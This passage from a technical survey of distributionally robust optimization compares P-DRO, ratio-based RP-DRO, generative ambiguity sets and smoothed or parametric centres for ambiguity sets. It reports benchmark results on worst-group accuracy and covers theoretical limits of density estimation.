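where m is the number of validation examples. This uses the same stand-in ratio as the classifier's training loss. Finding the true worst adversary for every saved classifier would require a separate optimisation each time.

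The penalty doesn't guarantee that an adversary stays close to p, so they also limit its estimated KL divergence to log 10. This limit allows an adversary to put all its weight on as little as 10% of the validation examples.

The estimate again omits probability outside the data. In the four-outcome example, the formula gives 0.076 on the sample, while the adversary's true divergence from p is 0.113. This filter can therefore accept adversaries whose divergence from p exceeds the limit.

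Michel and colleagues compared stopping rules for one P-DRO configuration on BiasedSST. The accuracies are for the worst group in the validation data.

| Stopping rule | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best average accuracy | 0.00 |
| Lowest worst-case loss over saved adversaries | 25.22 |
| The same, with the KL limit | 31.30 |
| The same, keeping only the best classifier so far | 32.17 |
| Best worst-group accuracy, using group labels | 50.95 |

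Keeping only one classifier saves memory without a clear loss of accuracy. But the last row shows that training produced much better classifiers than the ones the other rules selected.

The adversary's learning rate also mattered. In another comparison on BiasedSST, worst-group validation accuracy was 44.74% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 28.62% at 10⁻⁵ and 25.57% at 10⁻³. Changing τ from 0.01 to 0.001 left accuracy at 44.74%, and raising τ to 0.1 reduced it to 39.72%. The smaller effect of τ is surprising, because the weights depend strongly on it. At τ = 0.01, an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. How fast the adversary learns may therefore limit it more than the penalty does.

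### Results on text

In the main experiments, the adversary was a six-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. Michel and colleagues trained it first on Wikipedia text and then on the task's examples, with a label token before each text so that the model covered inputs and labels together.

Besides BiasedSST, they used two collections of tweets labelled for toxic language. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets in three categories, and FDCL18 is the collection of about 100,000 described earlier. They again grouped the tweets by label and English variety, and combined groups with fewer than 100 test examples. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets, over five runs.

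| Method | BiasedSST | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.15 (95.09) | 53.19 (69.44) | 19.57 (81.56) |
| Reweighting under a KL limit | 28.11 (92.45) | 54.13 (70.54) | 17.54 (81.20) |
| P-DRO | 34.98 (84.21) | 69.06 (69.69) | 30.25 (79.91) |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71 (77.91) | 74.50 (65.79) | 55.23 (72.43) |

P-DRO's clearest improvement was on DWMW17, where it raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points over ordinary training without lowering average accuracy. Its standard deviation there was only 1.7 points.

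On BiasedSST, P-DRO clearly beat ordinary training, but its lead over reweighting is less certain. The difference is 7 points, while P-DRO's standard deviation over the five runs was 9.4 points. Its average accuracy was also 8 points lower. The reweighting baseline calculated its weights separately within each minibatch, which may have hurt its performance.

On FDCL18, P-DRO's standard deviation was 10.1 points, about as large as its lead over ordinary training. Michel and colleagues also tried using group labels to choose the stopping point and settings, but not for training. This raised ordinary training to 34.07% on the worst group, higher than P-DRO without the labels, and P-DRO to 47.61%. Labelling the groups in a small validation set may therefore be worth the effort, even when using P-DRO.

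P-DRO's classifier did better with a weaker language model as the adversary. When Michel and colleagues replaced the transformer with a small recurrent network on BiasedSST, the adversary predicted the text much less well, and its perplexity rose from 49.8 to 227.0. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.98% to 43.68%, and average accuracy from 84.21% to 86.58%. The search over settings was not identical, so the smaller model may not be the cause. But the result fits the way P-DRO works, because the classifier uses the adversary only to weight real examples and never trains on text it generates.

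P-DRO only works with generative models that can compute exact probabilities. Michel and colleagues reported in 2022 that suitable image models were too slow to use, and that the method's many approximations and settings were another drawback. Their successor method drops the generative model and trains a network to output the weights directly.

### Reversing the divergence in the constraint

P-DRO begins with a limit on KL(q_ψ‖p) and reverses the divergence only when it fits the adversary to q*. One could instead define the ambiguity set with the reversed divergence, KL(p̂‖q), from the start. On its own, this constraint does not distinguish between unseen points, but requiring q to be a generative model adds information about which of them are plausible.

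Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, do this with diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and with variational autoencoders, which generate it from a small set of hidden variables. They limit the adversary's reconstruction loss J, a measure of how well it reproduces the original data. They prove that

KL(p‖q_ψ) ≤ J(ψ) + R + C

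where R and C don't depend on the parameters that the adversary changes. Limiting J therefore limits the reversed divergence from p.

C includes the negative entropy of the data distribution. If p̂ replaces p and the data are continuous, C is infinite and the inequality is uninformative. J is still finite because it can be computed from draws alone, so the constraint can still be used. As in P-DRO, the infinite term doesn't depend on ψ.

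Wen and Yang's adversary maximises the expected loss on examples that it generates, minus a penalty on J that grows when J exceeds its limit. The adversary can therefore generate high-loss examples outside the sample, and the main model can learn from them because it trains on what the adversary generates. This approach brings back the gradient noise that P-DRO avoids. Wen and Yang handle the noise with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that limits the size of each update.

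They tested the method on forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity. They trained on two years of data from California and tested on other years and on data from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table shows the mean squared error over 14 test sets and the training time.

| Method | Average error | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 143 |
| Reweighting under a KL limit | 0.0288 | 149 |
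| Ordinary training with added diffusion-model data | 0.0271 | 130 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 1,799 |
| Wen and Yang, autoencoder | 0.0168 | 494 |
| Wen and Yang, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 1,897 |

Wen and Yang's method had a lower error than P-DRO on every test set. It also improved when they enlarged the diffusion model. Halving the network's width raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178. The quality of the generator matters more here than in P-DRO because the forecasting model trains on the generator's output.

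Wen and Yang attribute P-DRO's weaker result partly to its KL constraint, which they say forces the adversary to share the support of the original distribution. This is true of the exact objective, but P-DRO's reversed loss allows the adversary to put probability outside the sample. The more important restriction is probably that the forecasting model still trains only on the original examples. The comparison may also have disadvantaged P-DRO, which needs exact probabilities, because the diffusion model used here provides only a bound on them.

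A limit on J keeps the adversary good at reproducing the data but doesn't directly limit how far a generated example can be from a real one. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also uses a generator as the adversary, but limits it with a Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on transport distances.

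## What changes when the adversary is a weighting function instead of a distribution?

P-DRO needs its generative model only to weight real examples. In Michel and colleagues' 2022 successor, ratio-based P-DRO (RP-DRO), a network outputs the weights directly.

### The density ratio as the adversary

RP-DRO's adversary is a function r_ψ(x, y) that is never negative and averages 1 under p. It defines the distribution q = p · r_ψ, which has probability zero wherever p does. So q ≪ p holds by construction, and r_ψ is the density ratio dq/dp. The objective is

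min over θ of [ max over ψ of E_p[r_ψ ℓ_θ] ], subject to E_p[r_ψ log r_ψ] ≤ κ and E_p[r_ψ] = 1

The first constraint is the usual limit on KL(q‖p), written in terms of the ratio. All three expressions are averages under p of quantities that the modeller can compute at any point, so p̂ can replace p in each. RP-DRO needs no stand-in for p's density, whereas P-DRO needed several.

In the four-outcome example, a function with the candidate q's weights of 0.89, 0.8, 1 and 2 gives outcome 3 a weight of 2, but that weight is never used because outcome 3 isn't in the sample {0, 0, 1, 2}. The weights average 0.89 on this sample. Rescaling them to average 1 gives a weighted loss of 0.78, barely above the unweighted 0.75 and far below the correct 2.6. In a large sample, about a tenth of the draws would be outcome 3, and the same function would give a weighted loss close to 2.6.

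RP-DRO therefore remains a reweighting method, with the same limits as the others.

In practice, r_ψ is proportional to e^{f_ψ(x, y)}, where f_ψ is the output of a neural network, and a penalty of strength τ replaces the KL limit. If the network could give every example its own value of f, the best choice would be ℓ/τ, which gives exponential weights. Any advantage over ordinary KL-based reweighting must come from the network not reaching that solution.

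### Keeping the average weight at 1

Without the second constraint, the adversary could double its objective by doubling every weight. Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean running the adversary on the whole training set at every step, so Michel and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing it approximately within each mini-batch of b examples.

One is a penalty, which they call self-normalisation. The adversary maximises

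(1/b) Σ r_i ℓ_i − β ( log( (1/b) Σ r_i ) )²

minus the KL penalty. If β is very large, the weights in every mini-batch must average almost exactly 1. That is possible only if nearly all weights are equal, so training becomes ordinary training. A small β lets the total weight drift, and the modeller has to find a value in between.

The other way is to divide by the total within the mini-batch:

r̃_i = e^{f_i} / Σ_j e^{f_j}

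The adversary then maximises Σ r̃_i ℓ_i − τ Σ r̃_i log r̃_i, with no β to tune. But an example's weight depends on which other examples are in its mini-batch. With a batch size of 1, every example gets a weight of 1 and the method is the same as ordinary training.

Small batches have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and the adversary gives each member ten times the weight of a non-member. The group should then receive 34.5% of the total weight. The table shows its average share in practice.

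| Batch size | Batches without the group | Group's average share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 14.5% |
| 16 | 44% | 26.5% |
| 64 | 4% | 32.3% |

Michel and colleagues found a similar pattern on BiasedSST, the sentiment task with an added marker. Worst-group accuracy was about 38% at batch sizes of 4 and 8, and between 42% and 44% at sizes from 16 to 128. They ran each size only three times, and the standard deviations at the two largest sizes were about 7 and 8 points, so the differences among sizes of 16 and up mean little. Ordinary training scored 32.97% in this experiment but 2.15% in their main results. They don't explain the gap, so the figures from this experiment are best compared only with each other.

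Dividing by the batch total gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the best β. The two were about equal when group labels were used to choose the stopping point.

### One function for all examples

Like P-DRO's language model, RP-DRO's network computes all the weights from the same parameters, so similar examples tend to get similar weights. This should make the method less sensitive to individual mislabelled examples.

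To test this, Michel and colleagues replaced labels in the BiasedSST training set at random. With 10% noise, the average accuracy of methods with free weights fell from about 85% to about 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5 points. They used one setting per method, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

They also looked at which validation reviews received the most weight after one pass through the training data. The classifier did worst on positive reviews with the marker, which make up only 2.5% of the training data. This group made up 26% of the 10% of reviews that the RP-DRO adversary weighted most, but 9.19% of the 10% with the highest loss. All ten of the most heavily weighted reviews belonged to this group, compared with only one of the ten with the highest loss. Several of the other nine were hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the marker.

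The adversary in these experiments was about as large as the classifier, so with enough training it might still learn to single out examples. Michel and colleagues suspected that training the two networks one gradient step at a time prevents this, because the classifier changes before the adversary can fit its losses closely. In a small problem with two groups, they let the adversary take extra steps between the classifier's updates. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and it fell further for larger adversaries. With 100 steps per update, training failed to converge even with a linear adversary. So RP-DRO does better when it solves its inner maximisation badly, and its training loss, like P-DRO's, is not an upper bound on the worst case.

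The other option is to make the adversary too simple to fit individual examples. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, had already trained a network to assign weights, and on their small datasets a linear adversary worked best. They warn that a more expressive one may overfit to outliers. Their weights are

1 + n f_i / Σ_j f_j

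where f_i is the adversary's output, between 0 and 1. These weights average 2 and never fall below 1, so every example keeps at least half of its ordinary share.

A coarser approach gives every example in a bin the same weight. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts a language model's training prompts into bins by their current difficulty and lets the adversary weight the bins. It scores each bin by its average loss, because a total would favour bins just for being common.

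### Results in 2022

Michel and colleagues tested RP-DRO on two text datasets, BiasedSST and FDCL18 (the collection of about 100,000 tweets), and two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. They chose the stopping point and τ without group labels, using the worst reweighted validation error rate over all saved adversaries. The table shows worst-group test accuracy over five runs, with average accuracy in brackets.

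| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.15 (95.09) | 19.57 (81.56) | 68.32 (89.23) | 40.33 (95.89) |
| Reweighting under a KL limit | 28.11 (92.45) | 17.54 (81.20) | 72.21 (90.54) | 43.33 (95.72) |
| P-DRO | 34.98 (84.21) | 30.25 (79.91) | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 50.70 (86.60) | 53.52 (76.62) | 73.49 (90.15) | 55.78 (93.10) |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.71 (77.91) | 55.23 (72.43) | 85.60 (89.12) | 89.22 (92.59) |

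The result on FDCL18 is the most convincing. RP-DRO came within 2 points of group DRO, and its standard deviation was only 1.7 points, compared with 10.1 for P-DRO. However, it lost 5 points of average accuracy.

On Waterbirds, RP-DRO led KL-based reweighting by 1.3 points with a standard deviation of 3.0, so there is no clear difference. On CelebA it led by 12 points, though with a standard deviation of 9.2, and it was still 33 points behind group DRO.

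### Worst-group accuracy without group labels in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have closed most of that gap on the two image datasets. The first five rows of the table come from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods that use no group labels, not even to choose settings. The last four rows come from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), which reruns several methods, some with group labels, under one training setup.

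| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| CVaR-DRO (weights the worst fraction) | No | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Just Train Twice (reweights early mistakes) | No | 71.2 | 48.3 |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | No | 91.0 | 81.9 |
| MARLA | No | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary training | No | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| ShortcutProbe | No | 85.6 | 82.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.3 | 87.6 |
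| Deep feature reweighting (retrains the last layer) | Yes | 92.2 | 89.9 |

Neither comparison includes RP-DRO, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scores 69.1% and 74.1% in the table, 68.3% in Michel and colleagues' experiments and 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). CVaR-DRO varies even more, from 44.7% in Michel and colleagues' experiments to 75.5% in the table. Still, the best methods in the upper part of the table gained more than 20 points over ordinary training on both datasets, while RP-DRO gained 5 on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA.

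These gains come from combining diverse classifiers, not from a better adversary. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network in the ordinary way and freezes everything except its last layer. It then replaces that layer with an ensemble of simple classifiers, fit to held-out data with a penalty for resembling each other. The idea is that if one classifier gets a group wrong, another is likely to do better on it.

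Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, does reweight examples, with weights proportional to e^{γ(1 − c)}, where c is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This is the exponential formula again, with 1 − c as the loss, which can't exceed 1. But MARLA applies the weights to a fifth of the training data, which the original network never saw, and lets them adjust the model only along a few directions in which errors concentrate. When the researchers allowed the whole last layer to change, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.1% to 82.0%. Both methods avoid the perfect fit that makes weights ineffective.

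Choosing settings without group labels remains difficult. When the validation data has group labels, Just Train Twice reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, far above its scores in the table. Those higher figures come from the original paper, though, and the implementations may differ. Robust training can also lower worst-group accuracy. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, worst-group accuracy was 93.3% with ordinary training, 88.7% with CVaR-DRO and 67.2% with Just Train Twice.

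Label-free methods also share a limit that none of them can avoid. Alavi points out that two causal explanations can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ on which feature will stay reliable, so data alone can't settle whether a classifier should use the bird or the background. Alavi's method adds information by editing images, for example by replacing the background, and training on the results. It scored 93.5% on Waterbirds with the same operations that the designers had used to build the benchmark. With edits from a generative model, it scored 80.0% on Waterbirds and 42.8% on CelebA, slightly below ordinary training.

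### When only the inputs shift

RP-DRO's weights depend on the label as well as the input. In many applications, the modeller expects the inputs to change but not the probability of each label given the input. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, study this case and find that the sample can't replace p unless the weights are smooth.

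Consider all groups that depend only on the inputs and make up at least a fraction α of the population. The worst expected loss over these groups is

inf over η of { (1/α) · E_p[ (E[ℓ | x] − η)₊ ] + η }

This dual form replaces the ℓ in the dual form for ordinary reweighting with E[ℓ | x], the average loss over the labels that the input x could have. If each x appears only once in the sample, we see only one label for it, and the loss on that label is a poor estimate of the average.

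Suppose every label is a fair coin toss, so the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability for every input. Every group of inputs then has an expected loss of 0.5. But at α = 0.3, the formula with single losses gives 1 in any large sample, because it selects the examples that happened to have a loss of 1. More data doesn't help, and requiring the weights to be a function of x doesn't either, because if all the inputs are different, such a function can still give every example any weight.

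This failure occurs because the sample doesn't contain the conditional loss. Absolute continuity isn't the cause, since each of these groups has a density ratio to p.

One remedy is to collect several labels for each input, for example from different annotators. With m labels for each of n inputs, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or 1/√n, whichever is larger. If that is impossible, the modeller can require the weighting function h to change gradually:

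|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The adversary can then raise the weight of a noisy example only by also raising the weights of its neighbours, and their noise tends to cancel out. At L = 0, all weights are equal, as in ordinary training. As L grows without limit, the adversary can again choose any weights. For a suitable L, the worst case covers every large enough group whose density ratio is this smooth, but it may not cover a group with a sharp boundary.

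Duchi and colleagues recommend a version that also limits the average squared weight. In its dual form, the modeller may move loss from one example to another, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them, and only the loss that remains above η counts. If the conditional loss is smooth and the inputs have d dimensions, their bound on the fitted model's excess worst-case loss shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)). At d = 10, halving the bound requires 2,048 times as much data. In their simulations, though, the method beat both ordinary training and unrestricted reweighting even with 50 dimensions, once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

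They also tested linear classifiers on the COMPAS reoffending data, using 100 random splits into training and test sets. Each of seven attributes, such as sex or age, divided people into two groups, and they measured the error in the group that did worse. With ordinary training, this error was about 38% for six attributes and 44.6% for the seventh, being young. Reweighting without a smoothness limit raised these errors, by between 4 and 11 percentage points in one version. Smooth reweighting with L = 0.001 lowered six of them by between 1.1 and 2.6 points and left the other about the same.

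Unlike the smoothness limit, RP-DRO doesn't require a distance between inputs, but nothing guarantees how smooth its weights are.

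## Does it help to smooth the sample first?

RP-DRO's adversary can't leave the sample because its reference distribution is still p̂. A modeller can instead replace p̂ with a distribution c that also gives probability to points outside the sample, and centre the ambiguity set on c:

min over θ of [ max over q with KL(q‖c) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ_θ] ]

If c is positive wherever p is, KL(p‖c) is often finite, and when it is, a large enough ball centred at c contains p. The modeller has to choose both c and the radius.

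### Mixing the sample with a base distribution

The simplest centre is a mixture:

c = (1 − ε) p̂ + ε H

Here H is a base distribution that covers every possible outcome, and ε is its weight. The table uses the four-outcome example with a uniform H. The last column gives the worst-case expected loss within a radius of 0.025.

| Weight ε | Centre c | KL(p‖c) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25, 0) | ∞ | 0.94 |
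| 0.02 | (0.495, 0.25, 0.25, 0.005) | 0.212 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | (0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.025 | 1.79 |
| 0.36 | (0.41, 0.25, 0.25, 0.09) | 0.008 | 2.32 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.128 | 4.17 |

Any positive ε makes the divergence finite, but the worst case depends heavily on the modeller's choice of ε. The true expected loss is 1.65. If the radius is just large enough to reach p, the worst case is 1.79 at both ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.2, but finding that radius requires knowing p.

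Choosing ε from the sample gives opposite answers depending on the method. Maximum likelihood sets ε to 0, because no distribution makes the sample more likely than p̂ does. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from the other three, sets ε to 1 and so ignores the sample, because outcomes 1 and 2 appear only once each and p̂ gives them no probability when they are left out.

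With continuous data, mixing is no use even if the modeller picks ε well. A new draw from p almost never lands exactly on a training point, and everywhere else the density of c is ε times that of H. It follows that

KL(p‖c) = KL(p‖H) + log(1/ε)

The first term is the divergence of p from the base distribution alone, so including the sample only moves the centre further from p. Much the same happens with text when new sentences rarely repeat training sentences, even if H is a good language model.

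Recent work still uses blended centres. *A Gauge Set Framework for Flexible Robustness Design* (Wei, Yu and Zhang, 2025) describes a planner who has few incident records and combines them with prior knowledge to decide where to put an emergency response facility. The framework lets the planner choose the centre of the ambiguity set separately from the measure of distance, but it assumes that the centre already covers every possible outcome.

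### Dirichlet process centres

Bayesian statistics offers a rule for the weight. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over distributions, with a base distribution H and a concentration α > 0. If the modeller uses it as a prior, the average distribution after n observations is

c = (α H + n p̂) / (α + n)

This is the same mixture with ε = α/(α + n), so α acts as the number of imaginary observations drawn from H. In the example, α = 1 gives ε = 0.2, and α = 0.08 gives ε = 0.02. The weight on H now falls as n grows, but the modeller still has to choose α and H.

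The modeller can also use the posterior to set the radius, for instance by averaging KL(p′‖c) over distributions p′ drawn from it. In the example this gives a radius of 0.229 for α = 1 and 0.220 for α = 0.08, and both balls contain p. The radii are almost equal, but the worst cases are 3.16 and 1.82, so the prior still matters.

The rule fails for continuous data. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process puts all its probability on separate points, including new ones to which c gives probability zero, so the average divergence is infinite. Even the divergence of p from c grows with the sample size, because log(1/ε) is log((α + n)/α), or 6.9 for α = 1 and n = 999. Dirichlet process mixture models avoid this by spreading each point out with a smooth density, as kernel estimates do.

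### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate replaces each training point with a small bump. In d dimensions, with bandwidth h, it is

c(z) = (1/(n h^d)) Σ K((z − z_i)/h)

*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) lists the usual conditions on the kernel K, which must be symmetric and nonnegative, integrate to 1, and have mean zero. The book also allows a matrix of bandwidths, so the bumps can be wider in some directions than in others. The method assumes p has a density, and useful error bounds also need that density to be smooth.

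Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, put an f-divergence ball around an estimated density. Decision makers can choose the radius to reflect their risk aversion or derive it from statistical inference. *Data-driven individual and joint chance-constrained optimization via kernel smoothing* computes the radius from the standard errors of the density estimate at individual points and applies the method to production planning with uncertain plant output.

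Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, give the order of the radius that a kernel centre needs to cover p with high confidence:

max( (n h^d)^(−1/2), h² )

The first term is sampling noise, which grows as the bumps narrow, and the second is the bias from spreading the points out, which grows as the bumps widen. Setting the two equal gives h = n^(−1/(d+4)) and a radius of order n^(−2/(d+4)). Halving the radius takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension, 128 times as much in 10 dimensions and 4,096 times as much in 20.

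The tails of the kernel matter too. A Gaussian kernel gives every point positive density, but far from the data log c(z) falls in proportion to the squared distance to the nearest training point. If p has infinite variance, KL(p‖c) is therefore infinite for every n and h. A kernel that is zero beyond some distance does worse, because the divergence is infinite whenever p has any probability in the gaps between bumps.

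### Fitted parametric models

Another option is to fit a family of distributions with a few parameters and use the best-fitting member as the centre. P-DRO's fitted language model played a similar role when it stood in for p in the weights. Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, fit the parameters by maximum likelihood and set the radius to

ρ = f″(1) · χ²_D / (2n)

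where χ²_D is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom, D is the number of parameters, and f″(1) is 1 for KL. If p belongs to the family and the usual conditions for maximum likelihood hold, the ball contains p with a probability that approaches 95%.

This formula depends on the number of parameters but not on the dimension of the data. With 100 observations, the KL radius is 0.030 for two parameters and 0.157 for 20. Lam and Li warn that the method suits only models with a moderate number of parameters, which rules out most neural networks.

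If p doesn't belong to the family, more data can't close the gap. Iyengar and colleagues therefore assume a bound of the form

D(p, c) ≤ misspecification error + estimation error

where only the second term shrinks with n. The one-parameter model from the discussion of P-DRO, with probabilities proportional to a^z, illustrates the split. When it is fitted to the sample, KL(p‖c) is 0.025. About 0.021 of this is estimation error. The other 0.004 would remain with unlimited data.

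A radius that covers both errors protects the decision against a wrong model. For a radius ρ, defined with half of Pearson's chi-squared, Iyengar and colleagues prove that the robust decision's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

2√(ρV) + 2ρ^(3/4) · M*

with high probability. Here V and M* are the variance and the largest size of the loss under the best decision. Optimising directly against the fitted model, without an adversary, gives a similar bound, but with the largest loss under any decision in place of M*. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the robust decision is always better. They also require a radius at least as large as the misspecification error, which the modeller usually doesn't know.

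### No centre works for every distribution

Each of these centres relies on an assumption about p. Devroye and Gyorfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable, using a result they first published in 1990. For any method of estimating a distribution from data, there is some p whose total variation distance from the estimate stays above 1/4 at every sample size, with probability 1.

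In the proof, each observation is a number written in base 3, as 0.x₁x₂x₃…, and the digit positions are divided into two kinds. At some positions the digit is always 0, and at the others it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The event "digit k is 0" therefore has probability 1 if position k is of the first kind and 1/2 if it is of the second. An estimate within 1/4 of p in total variation gives this event a probability above 3/4 in the first case and below 3/4 in the second, so it correctly identifies the kind of every position.

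After n observations, a random digit has shown only 0s with probability 2^(−n). That is less than one in a thousand for n = 10, but there are infinitely many positions, so some random digits will look constant however large the sample is. No estimator can distinguish these from the digits that really are constant.

Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 × (total variation)², turns this into a lower bound of 1/8 for KL. But KL can even be infinite. Devroye and Györfi report a 1994 theorem by Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen that, for any estimator c of a distribution on the positive integers, there is a p with finite entropy for which KL(p‖c) is infinite with probability 1. Knowing that the outcomes are positive integers isn't enough to keep KL finite, because p may have heavier tails than the estimate.

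A KL ball of finite radius is therefore guaranteed to contain p only if the modeller assumes something about p, such as a finite list of outcomes or a limit on its tails. Lam avoids density estimation by using a set that doesn't need to contain p.

Total variation requires less. A histogram converges in total variation to any p that has a density, provided that the cells shrink and their number grows more slowly than n. But convergence doesn't provide a radius for a given sample. For discrete data, Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer show that no error bound can hold uniformly over all distributions, but that the modeller can compute a valid one from the sample. That bound could serve as the radius of a total variation ball, which lets the adversary move up to that much probability to the worst possible outcome.

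### Blurring both distributions

Kernel estimation converges slowly in high dimensions because it compares a smoothed sample with an unsmoothed p. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation*, add the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in each direction, to both p and the sample, giving p_σ and p̂_σ. At any fixed point, the density of p̂_σ is an average of n independent terms whose expected value is the density of p_σ. It is therefore unbiased, and its error shrinks like that of an ordinary average.

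Their bound on total variation applies when p is subgaussian with parameter K, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation K. The expected distance between p_σ and p̂_σ is then at most

(1/√2 + K/σ)^(d/2) · e^(3d/16) / √n

The rate in n is the same in every dimension, but the constant grows exponentially with d. If K = σ, guaranteeing an expected distance of 0.1 takes about 250 observations in one dimension, 900,000 in 10 dimensions and 8 billion in 20.

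If the support of p has diameter D, the expected KL(p̂_σ‖p_σ) is at most e^(D²/σ²)/n. This bound is 2.7/n when D = σ, but about 8,100/n when D = 3σ and 7 × 10¹⁰/n when D = 5σ. Because the smoothed sample is the first argument, the bound applies to a ball defined by KL(p̂_σ‖q), not the more common KL(q‖p̂_σ).

If the support is unbounded, rare outcomes can still make the chi-squared divergence infinite after smoothing. Goldfeld and colleagues construct a subgaussian p on infinitely many points whose spacing grows exponentially. Every finite sample misses infinitely many of these points, and the noise is too narrow to fill the gaps. Each missing point adds roughly the same amount to the expected chi-squared divergence between the blurred distributions, so the total is infinite at every n. The KL divergence still converges, but more slowly than 1/n.

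*Convergence of the Adapted Smoothed Empirical Measures* (2024) relaxes the condition on the tails to a condition on the moments of p. It proves the 1/√n rate for a weighted total variation distance and extends it beyond Gaussian noise.

These results are about p_σ, not p, so they don't contradict the impossibility theorem. In the digit construction, digit k changes an observation by at most 3^(−k). Noise with σ = 0.01 hides nearly everything after the first few digits, so distributions that differ only in later digits become almost identical.

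A ball around p̂_σ can therefore bound the expected loss under p_σ, where every example has added noise. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the expected losses under p and p_σ differ by at most Lσ√d. The bound is useful if this difference is small or if the model will be used on noisy data anyway. Liu and colleagues build the smoothing into the divergence instead.

### Computing the worst case from synthetic points

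Once the modeller has a centre c, the dual form turns the worst case into an average under c. If c is continuous, this average is usually a high-dimensional integral with no simple formula, so in practice the modeller draws m points from c and averages over them. The adversary then reweights these synthetic points.

The sampled centre again puts all its probability on separate points. As Iyengar and colleagues point out, its f-divergence from a continuous p can be infinite for any m, even if p lies well inside the ball around c. The computed value can still converge to the right one, for the same reason the plug-in value can.

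Synthetic draws also take little compute. In the four-outcome example, including outcome 3 with 99% probability takes 90 draws from the centre with ε = 0.2 and 919 from the centre with ε = 0.02.

Proving that m is large enough is harder. For chi-squared balls, Iyengar and colleagues' theorem requires a number of draws that grows roughly like n⁶ if the model is correct, so doubling the data multiplies it by about 64. That many draws are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

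Lam and Li avoid measuring any divergence from the synthetic sample. They study decisions that must satisfy a constraint with high probability, such as a stock level that covers demand 95% of the time. A standard method is to choose a stock level that covers every demand in the sample. We can be 90% confident that the highest of 45 observations is at or above the 95th percentile of demand, but only 79% confident with 30 observations.

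With 30 observations, Lam and Li's approach works as follows:

1. Fit a model with, say, two parameters. The KL radius is 5.99/60 = 0.100.
2. Find a probability δ such that any event with probability at most δ under the fitted model has probability at most 5% under every distribution in the ball. Here δ is 0.27%.
3. Draw enough synthetic demands for their maximum to exceed the level that the fitted model passes with probability δ, with 95% confidence. This takes about 1,110 draws.

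If the ball contains p with 95% probability, the stock level is high enough with at least 90% confidence. The synthetic draws make up for the missing data only if the two-parameter family is right. The radius is also a large-sample approximation. The plan is conservative as well. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the fitted model is exact, the highest of 1,110 draws is typically about 165, while a stock of 133 would be enough.

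Lam and Li also ask which distribution to draw the synthetic points from. For an f-divergence ball that contains distributions of any shape, the best choice is its centre. If the set contains only members of the fitted family, a mixture over several parameter values can need fewer draws, because it covers more of the distributions that p might be.

In supervised learning, the synthetic points also need labels. A demand or a portfolio return is a complete outcome, but a synthetic photograph can't be used to train a classifier without a label. With a kernel, the modeller can copy the label of the original example, which assumes that labels don't change within the bandwidth. With a uniform base distribution over pixel values, most synthetic images have no correct label.

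A model fitted jointly to inputs and labels can generate both, but its labelling errors then become training data. An adversary that favours high losses may give these errors extra weight, as it does with mislabelled examples in a real sample. Forecasting is easier, because a generated time series already contains the value to predict. In Wen and Yang's carbon-intensity test, ordinary training with added synthetic data did slightly better than reweighting the real data.

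## Which distances let the adversary put probability where there are no data?

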